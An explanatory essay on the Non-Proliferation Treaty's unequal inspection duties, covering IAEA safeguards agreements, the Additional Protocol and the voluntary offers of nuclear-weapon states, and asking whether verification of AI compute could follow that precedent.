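# The Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal inspections as a precedent for AI

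## Which two classes of state did the Non-Proliferation Treaty create?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970. Almost every state belongs to it, though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Liou, in *Legally bound*, an explainer for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), counts 191 parties, of which five are nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The other 186 are non-nuclear-weapon states, which have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check that they keep the promise.

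The inspectors come from the IAEA, which was founded in 1957 and is based in Vienna. Their work, called safeguards, consists of accounting, monitoring and inspection meant to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards are needed because uranium and plutonium can fuel either a power station or a bomb, so a country with a civilian nuclear industry already has part of what it would need for a weapon.

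By the 1960s a growing number of countries had such industries. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) traces the treaty back to Ireland, which raised the danger at the United Nations in 1958 and won unanimous support for a resolution in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union then did most of the drafting. Each put forward a text in 1965, and in August 1967 they presented identical texts that left Article III, on inspections, blank. They filled it in only after further hard negotiation, and the UN General Assembly adopted the finished treaty on 12 June 1968. According to the IAEA's record of the vote, four states voted against it and 21 abstained, among them Brazil, Argentina, India and France.

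The treaty divides states into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states by date. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Only the United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964) had done so. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months after the cut-off, so no government could qualify by rushing a test. India exploded its first device in 1974, so it can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

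The other states also cannot change the cutoff date on their own. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

### What each class promised

Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anybody, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive such weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Neither article stops the five from keeping the weapons they have or building more.

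Article III deals with inspection and begins, "Each non-nuclear-weapon State Party to the Treaty undertakes to accept safeguards." It has no matching sentence for the five nuclear-weapon states. Carlson and colleagues find two requirements in Article III's opening paragraph. The state must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and the safeguards must cover all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, wherever it controls them. The second requirement was new. Earlier safeguards had applied to particular items, often a reactor or a batch of fuel from a foreign supplier, and a state could legitimately keep other material uninspected.

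One part of Article III does bind every party. It bars them from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material will be under safeguards there. But the inspectors still go to the importing country, and the exporter only has to refuse a sale when they can't. According to Liou, the NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to conclude safeguards agreements at all. All five have signed voluntary ones, under which a state lists facilities and the IAEA may choose which of them to inspect.

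The treaty gave the non-nuclear-weapon states two assurances in return. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament, though in practice this burden falls on the states with nuclear arsenals.

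The treaty is more precise about safeguards than about disarmament. Article III gave non-nuclear-weapon states that were in the treaty from the start 180 days to begin negotiating a safeguards agreement, and then eighteen months to bring it into force. Some states took longer, and in mid-2025 the IAEA still counted three non-nuclear-weapon states without an agreement. Article VI calls for an end to the arms race "at an early date", but it sets no deadline for disarmament and provides no inspectorate to check on progress. A state that hides a few kilograms of plutonium has therefore broken a specific rule that inspectors can check. A nuclear-weapon state can keep its warheads for another thirty years and still say that it is negotiating, or that it would negotiate if others were serious.

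Article VI implies that the two classes were not meant to last for ever, but later events have made that reading harder to defend. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, and the nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons. At the treaty's review conference in May 2026, an early draft of the final document said that indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), that principle had disappeared by the fourth revision. The conference then became the third in a row to end with no agreed document, although the immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters afterwards that the nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that other states would keep their commitments if the five did not disarm.

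### Four kinds of inequality

The treaty is unequal, but "unequal" can mean four things here. An argument about one won't necessarily apply to another, so it helps to name them separately.

*Permission* concerns who may hold a dangerous technology. Under the NPT, France may have nuclear warheads and Germany may not. The treaty does not forbid France's warheads, but it doesn't grant France a right to them either, and Article VI commits France to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

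*Inspection duty* concerns which states must admit inspectors. Finland, which in 1972 became the first country to bring one of the new comprehensive agreements into force, had to declare all its peaceful nuclear material. Britain had no such obligation under the NPT. The IAEA applies safeguards to large amounts of plutonium in the United Kingdom, as Liou notes, but it does so because Britain offered to accept them.

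*Inspection effort*, or where the inspectors actually go, does not depend only on a state's legal duty. Japan, with its large nuclear industry, and a country with a single research reactor are both non-nuclear-weapon states with the same basic duty, but the IAEA will inspect Japan far more. The gap between the two classes looks enormous. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. A Japan Atomic Energy Agency summary of that year's results lists ten selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states, less than one per cent of the places the inspectors went.

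The number of places inspected is only a rough guide to the number of days spent inspecting them, however. The other locations include small sites that need very little attention, while a single plutonium store or enrichment plant can occupy a team for a long time. IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported, but that total is not broken down by class of state. The five probably account for more than one per cent of it, but their share would have to be much larger to change the basic picture.

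*Control* means who governs the inspecting body. When inspectors conclude that a state has broken its agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of member states, decides whether there has been non-compliance and reports it to the UN Security Council. On the Board, the nuclear-weapon states judge other countries on a duty they do not have themselves. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted on a resolution sending Iran's case to the Security Council. The Bulgarian outlet Поглед.инфо reported in *Техеран подготвя правен механизъм за излизане от ядрения договор* (2026) that the United States, Britain and France sponsored it with Germany, and that Russia and China voted against it.

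All five nuclear-weapon states had a vote, and they split. The resolution passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, and Russia and China could not block it. Unequal control inside the IAEA is therefore milder than the other three inequalities, because the five have seats and influence there but no veto. Each of them does have a veto in the Security Council, where the case went next.

A treaty can contain some of these four inequalities without the others. It could let only some states hold a dangerous technology and still inspect every state. It could also place the same duty on every state and then send nearly all the inspectors to a few of them. In the NPT, all four inequalities favor the same states, which makes it easy to assume that they must occur together.

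### From uranium to computing power

Inspectors could count the chips that supply AI's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, much as they count uranium. To train a leading model, a developer runs an immense number of arithmetic operations on many thousands of specialised chips in large buildings called data centres, usually for weeks or months. Developers also need data, skilled people and good algorithms. Chips are easier to count than algorithms, which anyone can copy onto a memory stick, because each chip can only be in one place at a time.

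That is the main reason compute attracts people who think about treaties. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so in principle an agency could record each one as it left the factory and then check that it was where its owner claimed. Big data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and have to get rid of the heat. Governments already try to control the chips at their borders. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes how the United States restricts China's access to high-end chips while licensing some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processor. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

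An inspector would need to count the chips and also learn what they were doing. The second task would be harder, because a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather.

A compute cap is a ceiling on the amount of compute that anyone may use for some purpose, such as a maximum number of operations in a single training run. It can be the same for every developer in every country. A compute quota is the amount that a treaty would allow a particular state to hold or use, and quotas can easily differ between states. A hypothetical treaty might allow one state a million advanced chips and another ten thousand. The two states would then have unequal permissions, but the quotas would not determine which of them had to let inspectors in.

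No treaty sets a cap or a quota, and governments are not close to agreeing on one. The closest step so far is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched in September 2026 with the backing of 22 political leaders. Among other things, it asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The Tribune's opinion piece *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) identifies the IAEA as the model for this institution. But the call is not binding, and it leaves the technical thresholds for later negotiation, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

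The United States and China, which produce the majority of the most capable AI systems, did not sign. They have set up their own dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* do not expect the talks to lead to comprehensive AI governance. In November 2026 President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

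This is close to the reverse of 1967, when the two strongest nuclear powers wrote the draft and took it to everyone else. Most of the states now asking for verification have far less compute than the two that stayed away, and they want the most advanced models checked. Signing such a call is not the same as volunteering for the inspections that Article III required only of the non-nuclear-weapon states. If there were a treaty on compute, could it also impose unequal duties to admit inspectors, and would the states with the heavier duty agree to it?

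## What must states without nuclear weapons show inspectors?

Article III leaves the details of inspection to the comprehensive safeguards agreement that each non-nuclear-weapon state concludes with the IAEA. These agreements are nearly identical because negotiators work from one model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153.

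Under the model, inspectors verify only that a state has not diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. They don't judge whether a reactor is safe or whether a country needs the enrichment plant it is building. A state may even take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling a submarine, once it has agreed an arrangement with the IAEA. Australia is discussing such an arrangement for its naval propulsion programme, according to *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna.

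### The state keeps the books

The state must first set up a national system for tracking nuclear material. It divides its nuclear industry into "material balance areas", each a plant or part of a plant where operators can measure everything that enters and leaves. For each area, the operator records every batch that arrives, leaves, is produced or is lost, and periodically measures the material actually there. The operator must keep these records for at least five years.

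The state must then send the IAEA an initial report listing all the nuclear material covered by the agreement, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The IAEA uses this report to build an inventory for the whole country. After that, the state reports changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened, and sends a full balance for each area within 30 days of a stocktake. It must also announce larger exports and imports in advance, so that inspectors can check a shipment before it leaves or as it is unpacked.

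The rule that "all nuclear material" is covered has exceptions. Ore in a mine is outside the agreement. The state reports only exports and imports of uranium that is past the mine but still too impure to enrich or make into fuel. The full procedures begin once the material is pure enough for either purpose. A state can also ask for small exemptions, up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium (low-enriched uranium counts for less than its full weight) and ten tonnes of natural uranium.

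States account for nuclear material as a warehouse accounts for stock. Suppose an area starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships out 450 kg. The books should show 250 kg. If the stocktake finds 247 kg, the other 3 kg are "material unaccounted for". Plutonium sticks to the insides of pipes and no scale is perfect, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean theft. The IAEA's formal result for each area is the amount of material unaccounted for and the accuracy of that figure.

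The state must also give the IAEA design information about each facility: its purpose, capacity, location and general layout, the route nuclear material takes through it, and how the operator measures that material. For a new plant, the state must provide this information as early as possible before any nuclear material arrives. Inspectors may visit to check the information against the facility itself. They then choose "strategic points", the places where they can best measure or watch the flow of material.

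Companies worry about their trade secrets, so the model safeguards agreement lets the IAEA ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a design is especially sensitive, the state can require inspectors to study the drawings on its premises, without taking copies to Vienna.

### What inspectors do on site

Inspectors check the state's figures independently. They compare the operator's records with the reports the state sent to Vienna, take their own measurements and send samples to laboratories.

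Inspectors can't be at every site all the time, so they also leave seals and cameras behind. A seal on a container or door shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit. If the seal is intact, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. A camera over a pool of spent reactor fuel records whether anyone has moved the fuel. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). These totals cover every state under safeguards, including the five nuclear-weapon states.

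The model agreement provides for ad hoc, routine and special inspections, and each gives the inspectors different access:

- Ad hoc inspections come first. Inspectors use them to check the initial report, and until they and the state have settled on the strategic points they may enter any location where that report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material. They also use ad hoc inspections to check shipments into and out of the country.
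- Routine inspections then take over and make up the regular work. They give access only to the strategic points and the records.
- Special inspections are for cases where the IAEA considers that what the state has told it, together with what routine inspections have found, isn't enough. Inspectors can then ask to see other places or information, but they need the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the Board of Governors can call on it to act without delay.

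Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most other sites. They may make some routine inspections without notice. The state can object to particular inspectors and send its own officials to accompany the rest. Inspectors may not operate any equipment, so they have to ask the operator to move things for them. Countries with large civilian industries pressed for limits like these when they negotiated the model agreement.

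Under paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board may report a state to the UN Security Council if it concludes that inspectors cannot confirm that the state has kept its safeguarded material out of weapons. The Board doesn't need proof of diversion, so it can report a state that keeps inspectors away from its material even if nobody has caught that state making a bomb.

### How much material, and how quickly?

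The agreement's objective is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The model agreement gives no numbers for either phrase, but the IAEA's safeguards glossary does. It defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time within which inspectors should detect diversion |
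|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The times reflect how much work it takes to turn the material into a weapon. A state with separated plutonium could make it into bomb parts within days or weeks. Plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive waste, so the state would first have to separate it chemically. A state with low-enriched uranium would have to enrich it much further before using it in a bomb.

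The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is an accounting threshold, and a skilled weapon designer could build a bomb with less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. The IAEA's figure allows for some loss in manufacture, but critics have argued for decades that it is too high.

Large plants pose a different problem, because a small percentage error in measurement can hide a large theft. A plant that processed 6,400 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within one per cent could be off by 64 kg, or eight significant quantities of 8 kg each, which is enough for several bombs. More frequent stocktakes help because less plutonium passes through between them, and cameras and seals help too. But bookkeeping alone can't give much assurance that 8 kg hasn't gone missing from a plant of that size.

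### The ceiling on routine inspection

The model also limits how much routine inspection a state must accept. Inspection is measured in person-days. A person-day is one inspector having access to a facility for up to eight hours in a day, and a person-year is 300 person-days. Paragraph 80 allows up to a sixth of a person-year, or 50 person-days, for each reactor or sealed store.

The allowance is much larger for other plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. Each such plant has a yearly ceiling of

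**30 × √E person-days**

where E is the plant's inventory or its annual throughput, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms". The ceiling can't fall below 1.5 person-years, or 450 person-days, however small the result of the formula.

Effective kilograms weight nuclear material by its usefulness for weapons. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. Uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more counts as its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent therefore counts as 0.81 effective kilograms (0.9 × 0.9). At 4 per cent, a typical level for power reactor fuel, one effective kilogram takes 625 kg of uranium.

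A hypothetical plutonium plant with an annual throughput of 400 kg could be inspected for at most 30 × √400 = 30 × 20 = 600 person-days a year. For a plant with a throughput of 6,400 kg, the limit would be 30 × √6,400 = 30 × 80 = 2,400 person-days. The second plant handles sixteen times as much plutonium, but inspectors may spend only four times as long there.

The smaller plant handles 50 significant quantities a year and the larger plant 800. At the ceiling on inspection time, inspectors have twelve person-days for each significant quantity at the smaller plant and three at the larger.

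The floor tilts things further. The formula gives exactly 450 person-days when E is 225, so every plant below that size has the same ceiling. A plant with 25 effective kilograms would get only 150 person-days from the formula, but the floor triples its allowance. (At 5 effective kilograms or less, paragraph 80 no longer applies and the plant gets at most one routine inspection a year.)

Scaling inspection time with the square root of the amount of material makes sense for tasks that take only a little more work at a large plant than at a small one. Accounts, for example, don't take sixteen times as long to read when the numbers in them are sixteen times as large. But the work of sampling can grow in proportion to the amount of material. Suppose the plutonium sat in identical 8 kg containers and somebody had emptied one of them. The smaller plant would have 50 containers, and inspectors who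 opened 25 at random would have an even chance of finding the empty one. At the larger plant they would have to open 400 of 800 for the same chance, which is sixteen times the work with four times the person-days. Inspectors at big plants therefore have to rely more on seals, cameras and automatic instruments.

The inspection ceiling is far lower for plants that handle low-enriched uranium. Except for reactors and sealed stores, it is 100 person-days plus 0.4 × √E. A fuel factory that processes 1,000 tonnes of 4 per cent uranium a year has an E of 1,600, so its ceiling is 116 person-days. A plutonium plant with the same E would have a ceiling of 1,200.

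All of these figures are maximums. The model agreement requires the IAEA to keep routine inspection to the minimum that will do the job, and lists factors to consider when setting the actual amount, including the form of the material, the quality of the state's own accounting and the character of its nuclear industry. In practice, the IAEA couldn't carry out many inspections on the scale of the larger plant's ceiling of 2,400 person-days. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent about 14,000 days in the field worldwide in 2023. Calendar days in the field and person-days of inspection aren't quite the same measure, but 2,400 would be around a sixth of that total.

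Under these ceilings, a country with one modest plutonium plant could face more inspection per kilogram than a country with a very large one. A country with only a few power reactors would face much less than either.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a large nuclear research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found it where it was supposed to be.

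After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, and they uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraqi scientists had been enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and later abandoned. They had also been working on gas centrifuges and the design of a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those the inspectors had visited.

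The inspectors had done their measurements properly. They had checked that Iraq's declaration was correct, and it mostly was, but they had hardly tested whether it was complete. If a state builds a secret plant and feeds it with undeclared uranium, inspectors will find nothing missing from its books, because the uranium was never recorded in them.

Paragraph 2 of the model gives the IAEA a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards cover *all* nuclear material in peaceful activities, including material the state has failed to declare. But routine inspectors could go only to the strategic points. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had to know where to look, and in the 1980s it had very few ways of finding out.

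After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from declared reactor fuel under safeguards, hoping to have a bomb within months. Allied bombing ended the attempt in January 1991. Safeguards were designed to catch this kind of diversion, but they might have caught it late, because inspectors normally came only about every six months.

North Korea soon exposed another weakness. In 1992, laboratory analysis of samples from its nuclear complex contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had separated. The IAEA demanded a special inspection of two undeclared sites in early 1993, and North Korea refused. The inspectors had good grounds for suspicion and had used the strongest tool in the agreement, but they still couldn't enter the sites.

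### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA used its existing powers to start taking environmental samples at places inspectors were already allowed to enter and to ask states for design information earlier. To go further, it needed states to accept new obligations. A committee of the Board, known as Committee 24, negotiated the text of these obligations, which the Board approved in May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540). *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), a Brookhaven National Laboratory report, describes the issues that divided the committee.

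A state that adopts the Protocol has to declare much more than its nuclear material. The wider declaration includes:

- uranium mines and plants that concentrate ore;
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material;
- factories that make certain sensitive equipment, such as parts for centrifuges;
- exports of specified nuclear equipment;
- every building on a nuclear site, with a description of its use;
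- the state's plans for its nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years.

The IAEA can compare each item with the others. A country that mines more uranium than its declared plants can use, or makes centrifuge parts without declaring an enrichment plant, will have to explain why. The IAEA also compares the declarations with satellite images and published research. It acquired more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025, Xinhua reported.

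The Protocol then gives inspectors a way to follow up, called complementary access. They can ask, at 24 hours' notice, to visit any place on a nuclear site and many of the other locations the state has declared. If they are already on the site for an inspection, the notice can be as short as two hours. If Iraq had been under such a rule, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door that afternoon. Iraq might have refused, but the refusal itself would have been a warning.

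During these visits inspectors can take environmental samples. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory examines the tiny particles it picks up. Enrichment and plutonium separation leave particles with distinctive mixtures of isotopes, which are very hard to clean up completely. A few specks of highly enriched uranium in a building the state calls a storeroom could reveal what happened there years before. The IAEA may also take samples across a wide area, but only after the Board approves the method and the agency consults the state.

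Inspectors still can't go wherever they like. Under the Protocol they may not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so they need a purpose for each visit. A state can also insist on "managed access", for example by covering a control panel or keeping visitors away from a confidential process, provided that the inspectors can still answer the question they came to resolve. Complementary access visits are also fairly rare. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* lists 183 that year, up from 140 in 2017 but only about 6 per cent of the 3,011 verifications in the field.

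Most governments and the IAEA treat the Protocol as voluntary, and some states with substantial nuclear industries, notably Brazil, have declined to sign it.

### What the IAEA can conclude

The IAEA publishes its findings each year in a Safeguards Statement. The wording for each state depends on which agreements it has. If a state has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA can find at most that the state's *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has the Protocol, the IAEA can find that *all* its nuclear material did. Officials call this finding the "broader conclusion".

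The newest Statement covers 2025. That year the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News. Of those states, 182 had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, and 138 of the 182 also had an Additional Protocol. The findings for the 182 were as follows.

| States | Finding for 2025 |
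|---|---|
| 75 with a Protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| 63 with a Protocol | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; the IAEA was still assessing whether there was anything undeclared |
| 32 without a Protocol | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| 11 without a Protocol, with an outdated small quantities protocol | No conclusion |
| Iran | No conclusion for material at several facilities |

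The second row shows that signing the Protocol doesn't earn the broader conclusion by itself. The IAEA has to study the declarations, resolve any inconsistencies and confirm that it has found no sign of undeclared activity, which can take years. It must also renew the conclusion annually. Rasheed (2026) reported in *UAE secures IAEA's highest nuclear safeguards assurance for fourth year* that the United Arab Emirates had received it for the fourth year.

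A state can also fail to get the broader conclusion through no fault of its own. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) explains that Ukraine couldn't get it for 2025 because the IAEA could not verify some material that Ukraine had declared earlier and no longer controlled. The inspectors found nothing in Ukraine that raised a proliferation concern.

Small quantities protocols suspend most of the procedures in the safeguards agreement for countries with little or no nuclear material. They are separate from the Additional Protocol. The original version suspended so much that the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion for states that still use it. The Board approved a stricter version in 2005, and Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia took steps to adopt it in 2025.

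The 182 exclude the three non-nuclear-weapon states that had no agreement in force at the end of 2025. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, which leaves one.

Iran is a much more serious case than any of these. In June 2025, shortly before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors have since been unable to verify the stock, which the European Union blames on Iran's "persistent lack of cooperation". The one-month detection time passed long ago, and the IAEA can't say whether Iran has diverted the uranium.

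The broader conclusion means that the IAEA looked widely and found no indication of undeclared material or activity. This isn't proof of innocence either, because a small, well-hidden laboratory could escape detection. But it does address whether a state has undeclared material or activity, which the inspectors in Iraq had barely been able to investigate.

### Fewer routine visits

A state that earns the broader conclusion can also face less routine inspection. The IAEA calls this arrangement "integrated safeguards", because it plans its work under the safeguards agreement and the Protocol together.

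Inspectors used to check spent fuel at reactors every three months because a state with a secret separation plant might extract the plutonium that quickly. If the IAEA has good reason to believe the state has no such plant, detecting stolen spent fuel is much less urgent, so the detection time can be extended to a year. The IAEA can then replace most of the quarterly visits with one annual inspection and a few random ones at short notice or none. The operator spends less time with inspectors but can't be sure when they will come.

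According to the JAEA summary, the IAEA applied integrated safeguards in 2024 in 71 of the 75 states that qualified by having the broader conclusion. Inspections of separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium can be reduced less, because a state could use these materials in a weapon without first processing them in a secret plant. But for a country whose nuclear industry consists mainly of power reactors, the Protocol can mean more paperwork, an occasional visit at two hours' notice and fewer inspections overall.

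## What inspections did the nuclear-weapon states accept?

The NPT did not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, but the United States offered to accept some while negotiators were still working on Article III. President Lyndon Johnson made the offer on 2 December 1967. He said that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would open its nuclear industry and government programmes to the IAEA, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". The nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs quotes the pledge in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Johnson also told other governments that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves".

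The offer sounded very large. According to The Press' *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967), a New Zealand newspaper report, it covered more than 80 reactors and left out only six, all in military establishments. Britain made a similar announcement, but the Soviet Union, which had always refused to let foreign inspectors police nuclear controls on its territory, did not.

### The complaint behind the pledge

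Countries with growing civilian nuclear industries expected inspection to put them at a disadvantage, because inspectors would have access to their plants and records but not to those of their American and British competitors. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's declassified history of the Johnson years describes these objections. Japan thought the IAEA's existing system was too intrusive and would hold back its nuclear industry. West Germany and Italy belonged to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which had its own inspectors. They feared that the treaty would wreck Euratom and that France, a fellow member, would escape inspection and gain a commercial advantage.

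Sweden proposed a treaty amendment requiring the nuclear powers to gradually place their peaceful activities under safeguards, and India demanded that the treaty impose international controls on every party. The American and Soviet co-chairmen of the talks quietly shelved Sweden's amendment and rejected India's demand.

Johnson had said that the treaty "must be equitable as between the nuclear and the nonnuclear-weapon powers". His pledge covered at least as many plants as Sweden's amendment, but it wasn't part of the treaty. The amendment would have legally required all the nuclear-weapon states to accept inspectors. Under the pledge, the United States could work out the terms later in its own agreement with the IAEA, and the Soviet Union had no such duty to accept inspectors.

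The offer helped with some allies. Canada had called Article III "discriminatory" but dropped the objection before Johnson spoke because it knew the offer was coming. Italy still refused to support any of the three drafts of Article III that the United States had put to its allies, and the wider bargaining over safeguards went on until 1971.

### How a voluntary offer works

Britain's voluntary offer agreement came into force in 1978, followed by those of the United States in 1980, France in 1981, the Soviet Union in 1985 and China in 1989. Britain later needed a new agreement because it left Euratom when it left the European Union.

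The IAEA can select facilities to inspect from a nuclear-weapon state's list, but it doesn't have to select any. The operator of a selected facility keeps accounts of its nuclear material and admits inspectors, much as an operator in Japan or Finland would. Being on the list has little practical effect on the other facilities.

The agreements differ in how a facility becomes eligible for inspection. The American and British agreements cover all civilian facilities except those the government excludes for national security reasons. The French, Russian and Chinese agreements cover only the facilities the government chooses to designate. A new civilian enrichment plant in the United States would therefore be eligible unless the government invoked national security, while one in Russia wouldn't be eligible until the government designated it.

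Even the broad agreements leave a lot to the government's judgement, because the United States decides which activities have direct national security significance. Hibbs accepts that, on paper, the American and British texts offer roughly what Johnson promised. But he concludes in Arms Control Wonk that none of the five agreements gives the IAEA anything close to the rights it has in a non-nuclear-weapon state.

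A nuclear-weapon state can also withdraw material from safeguards. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* quotes the IAEA's finding for 2019 that material under safeguards in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful activities "or had been withdrawn as provided for in the agreements". The IAEA added that there had been no withdrawals in France, Russia, Britain or the United States, but did not say the same about China.

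This finding is much narrower than those the IAEA makes for non-nuclear-weapon states. It covers only the selected facilities, not the rest of the country. Even at those facilities, the finding can hold if the state has lawfully removed some of the material.

### The Additional Protocols

The United States made a similar offer in the 1990s. While the IAEA's members were negotiating the Additional Protocol, many non-nuclear-weapon states strongly criticized it because it would add to inspections that the five nuclear-weapon states mostly escaped. To show goodwill, the United States agreed in 1998 to conclude a protocol of its own, according to Hibbs in *The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review*. Opposition in Congress and a lack of support within the Bush administration delayed that protocol's entry into force until 2009.

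The American protocol contains a "national security exclusion" that lets the government keep inspectors away from an activity altogether. This goes further than the managed access available to non-nuclear-weapon states.

The Bush administration also put on record its understanding that safeguards in the United States were meant to help the IAEA develop and apply safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states, not to account for American nuclear material.

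The other four also have protocols with restrictions on access. Britain's and France's allow complementary access, the short-notice visits that inspectors use to look for undeclared activity, but China's and Russia's do not provide for them. The United States was the first of the five to host such a visit.

It is hard to see what complementary access could reveal in a nuclear-weapon state. In Iraq, an undeclared enrichment plant was evidence of a secret weapons programme. The United States is known to have a weapons programme and has no duty to declare it to the IAEA, so an inspector who came across part of it would have discovered nothing illegal.

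The table compares what the five have accepted. The last column uses the 2019 list in Hiroshima for Global Peace.

| State | Facilities eligible for inspection | Additional Protocol in force | Complementary access | Facilities under safeguards in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All except those with direct national security significance | 2009 | Yes | One store |
| United Kingdom | All except those excluded for national security | 2004, since replaced | Yes | One enrichment plant, two stores |
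| France | Those France designates | 2004 | Yes | One fuel factory, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant |
| Russia | Those Russia designates | 2007 | No | One store |
| China | Those China designates | 2002 | No | One power reactor, one research reactor, one enrichment plant |

### Where the inspectors actually go

The 2019 list contains eleven facilities. The IAEA doesn't publish the number of inspections it carries out in these states, so outsiders can't tell whether inspectors visit a given store every month or once a year.

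In 1967 President Johnson offered to open more than 80 American reactors to inspection. In 2019 the IAEA was applying safeguards at only one American storage facility. The United States had kept its promise, because Johnson had promised only to permit inspections, and the IAEA mostly chose not to carry them out.

Hibbs asked IAEA officials about this repeatedly during Mohamed ElBaradei's twelve years as director general, which ended in 2009. They always gave him the same answer: the IAEA would add safeguards in a nuclear-weapon state only if there was a specific benefit or if a member state was willing to pay. In Arms Control Wonk he gives several examples of inspections that met this test:

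- China had two enrichment plants supplied by Russia. The IAEA inspected one of them because Russia had made safeguards a condition of the sale.
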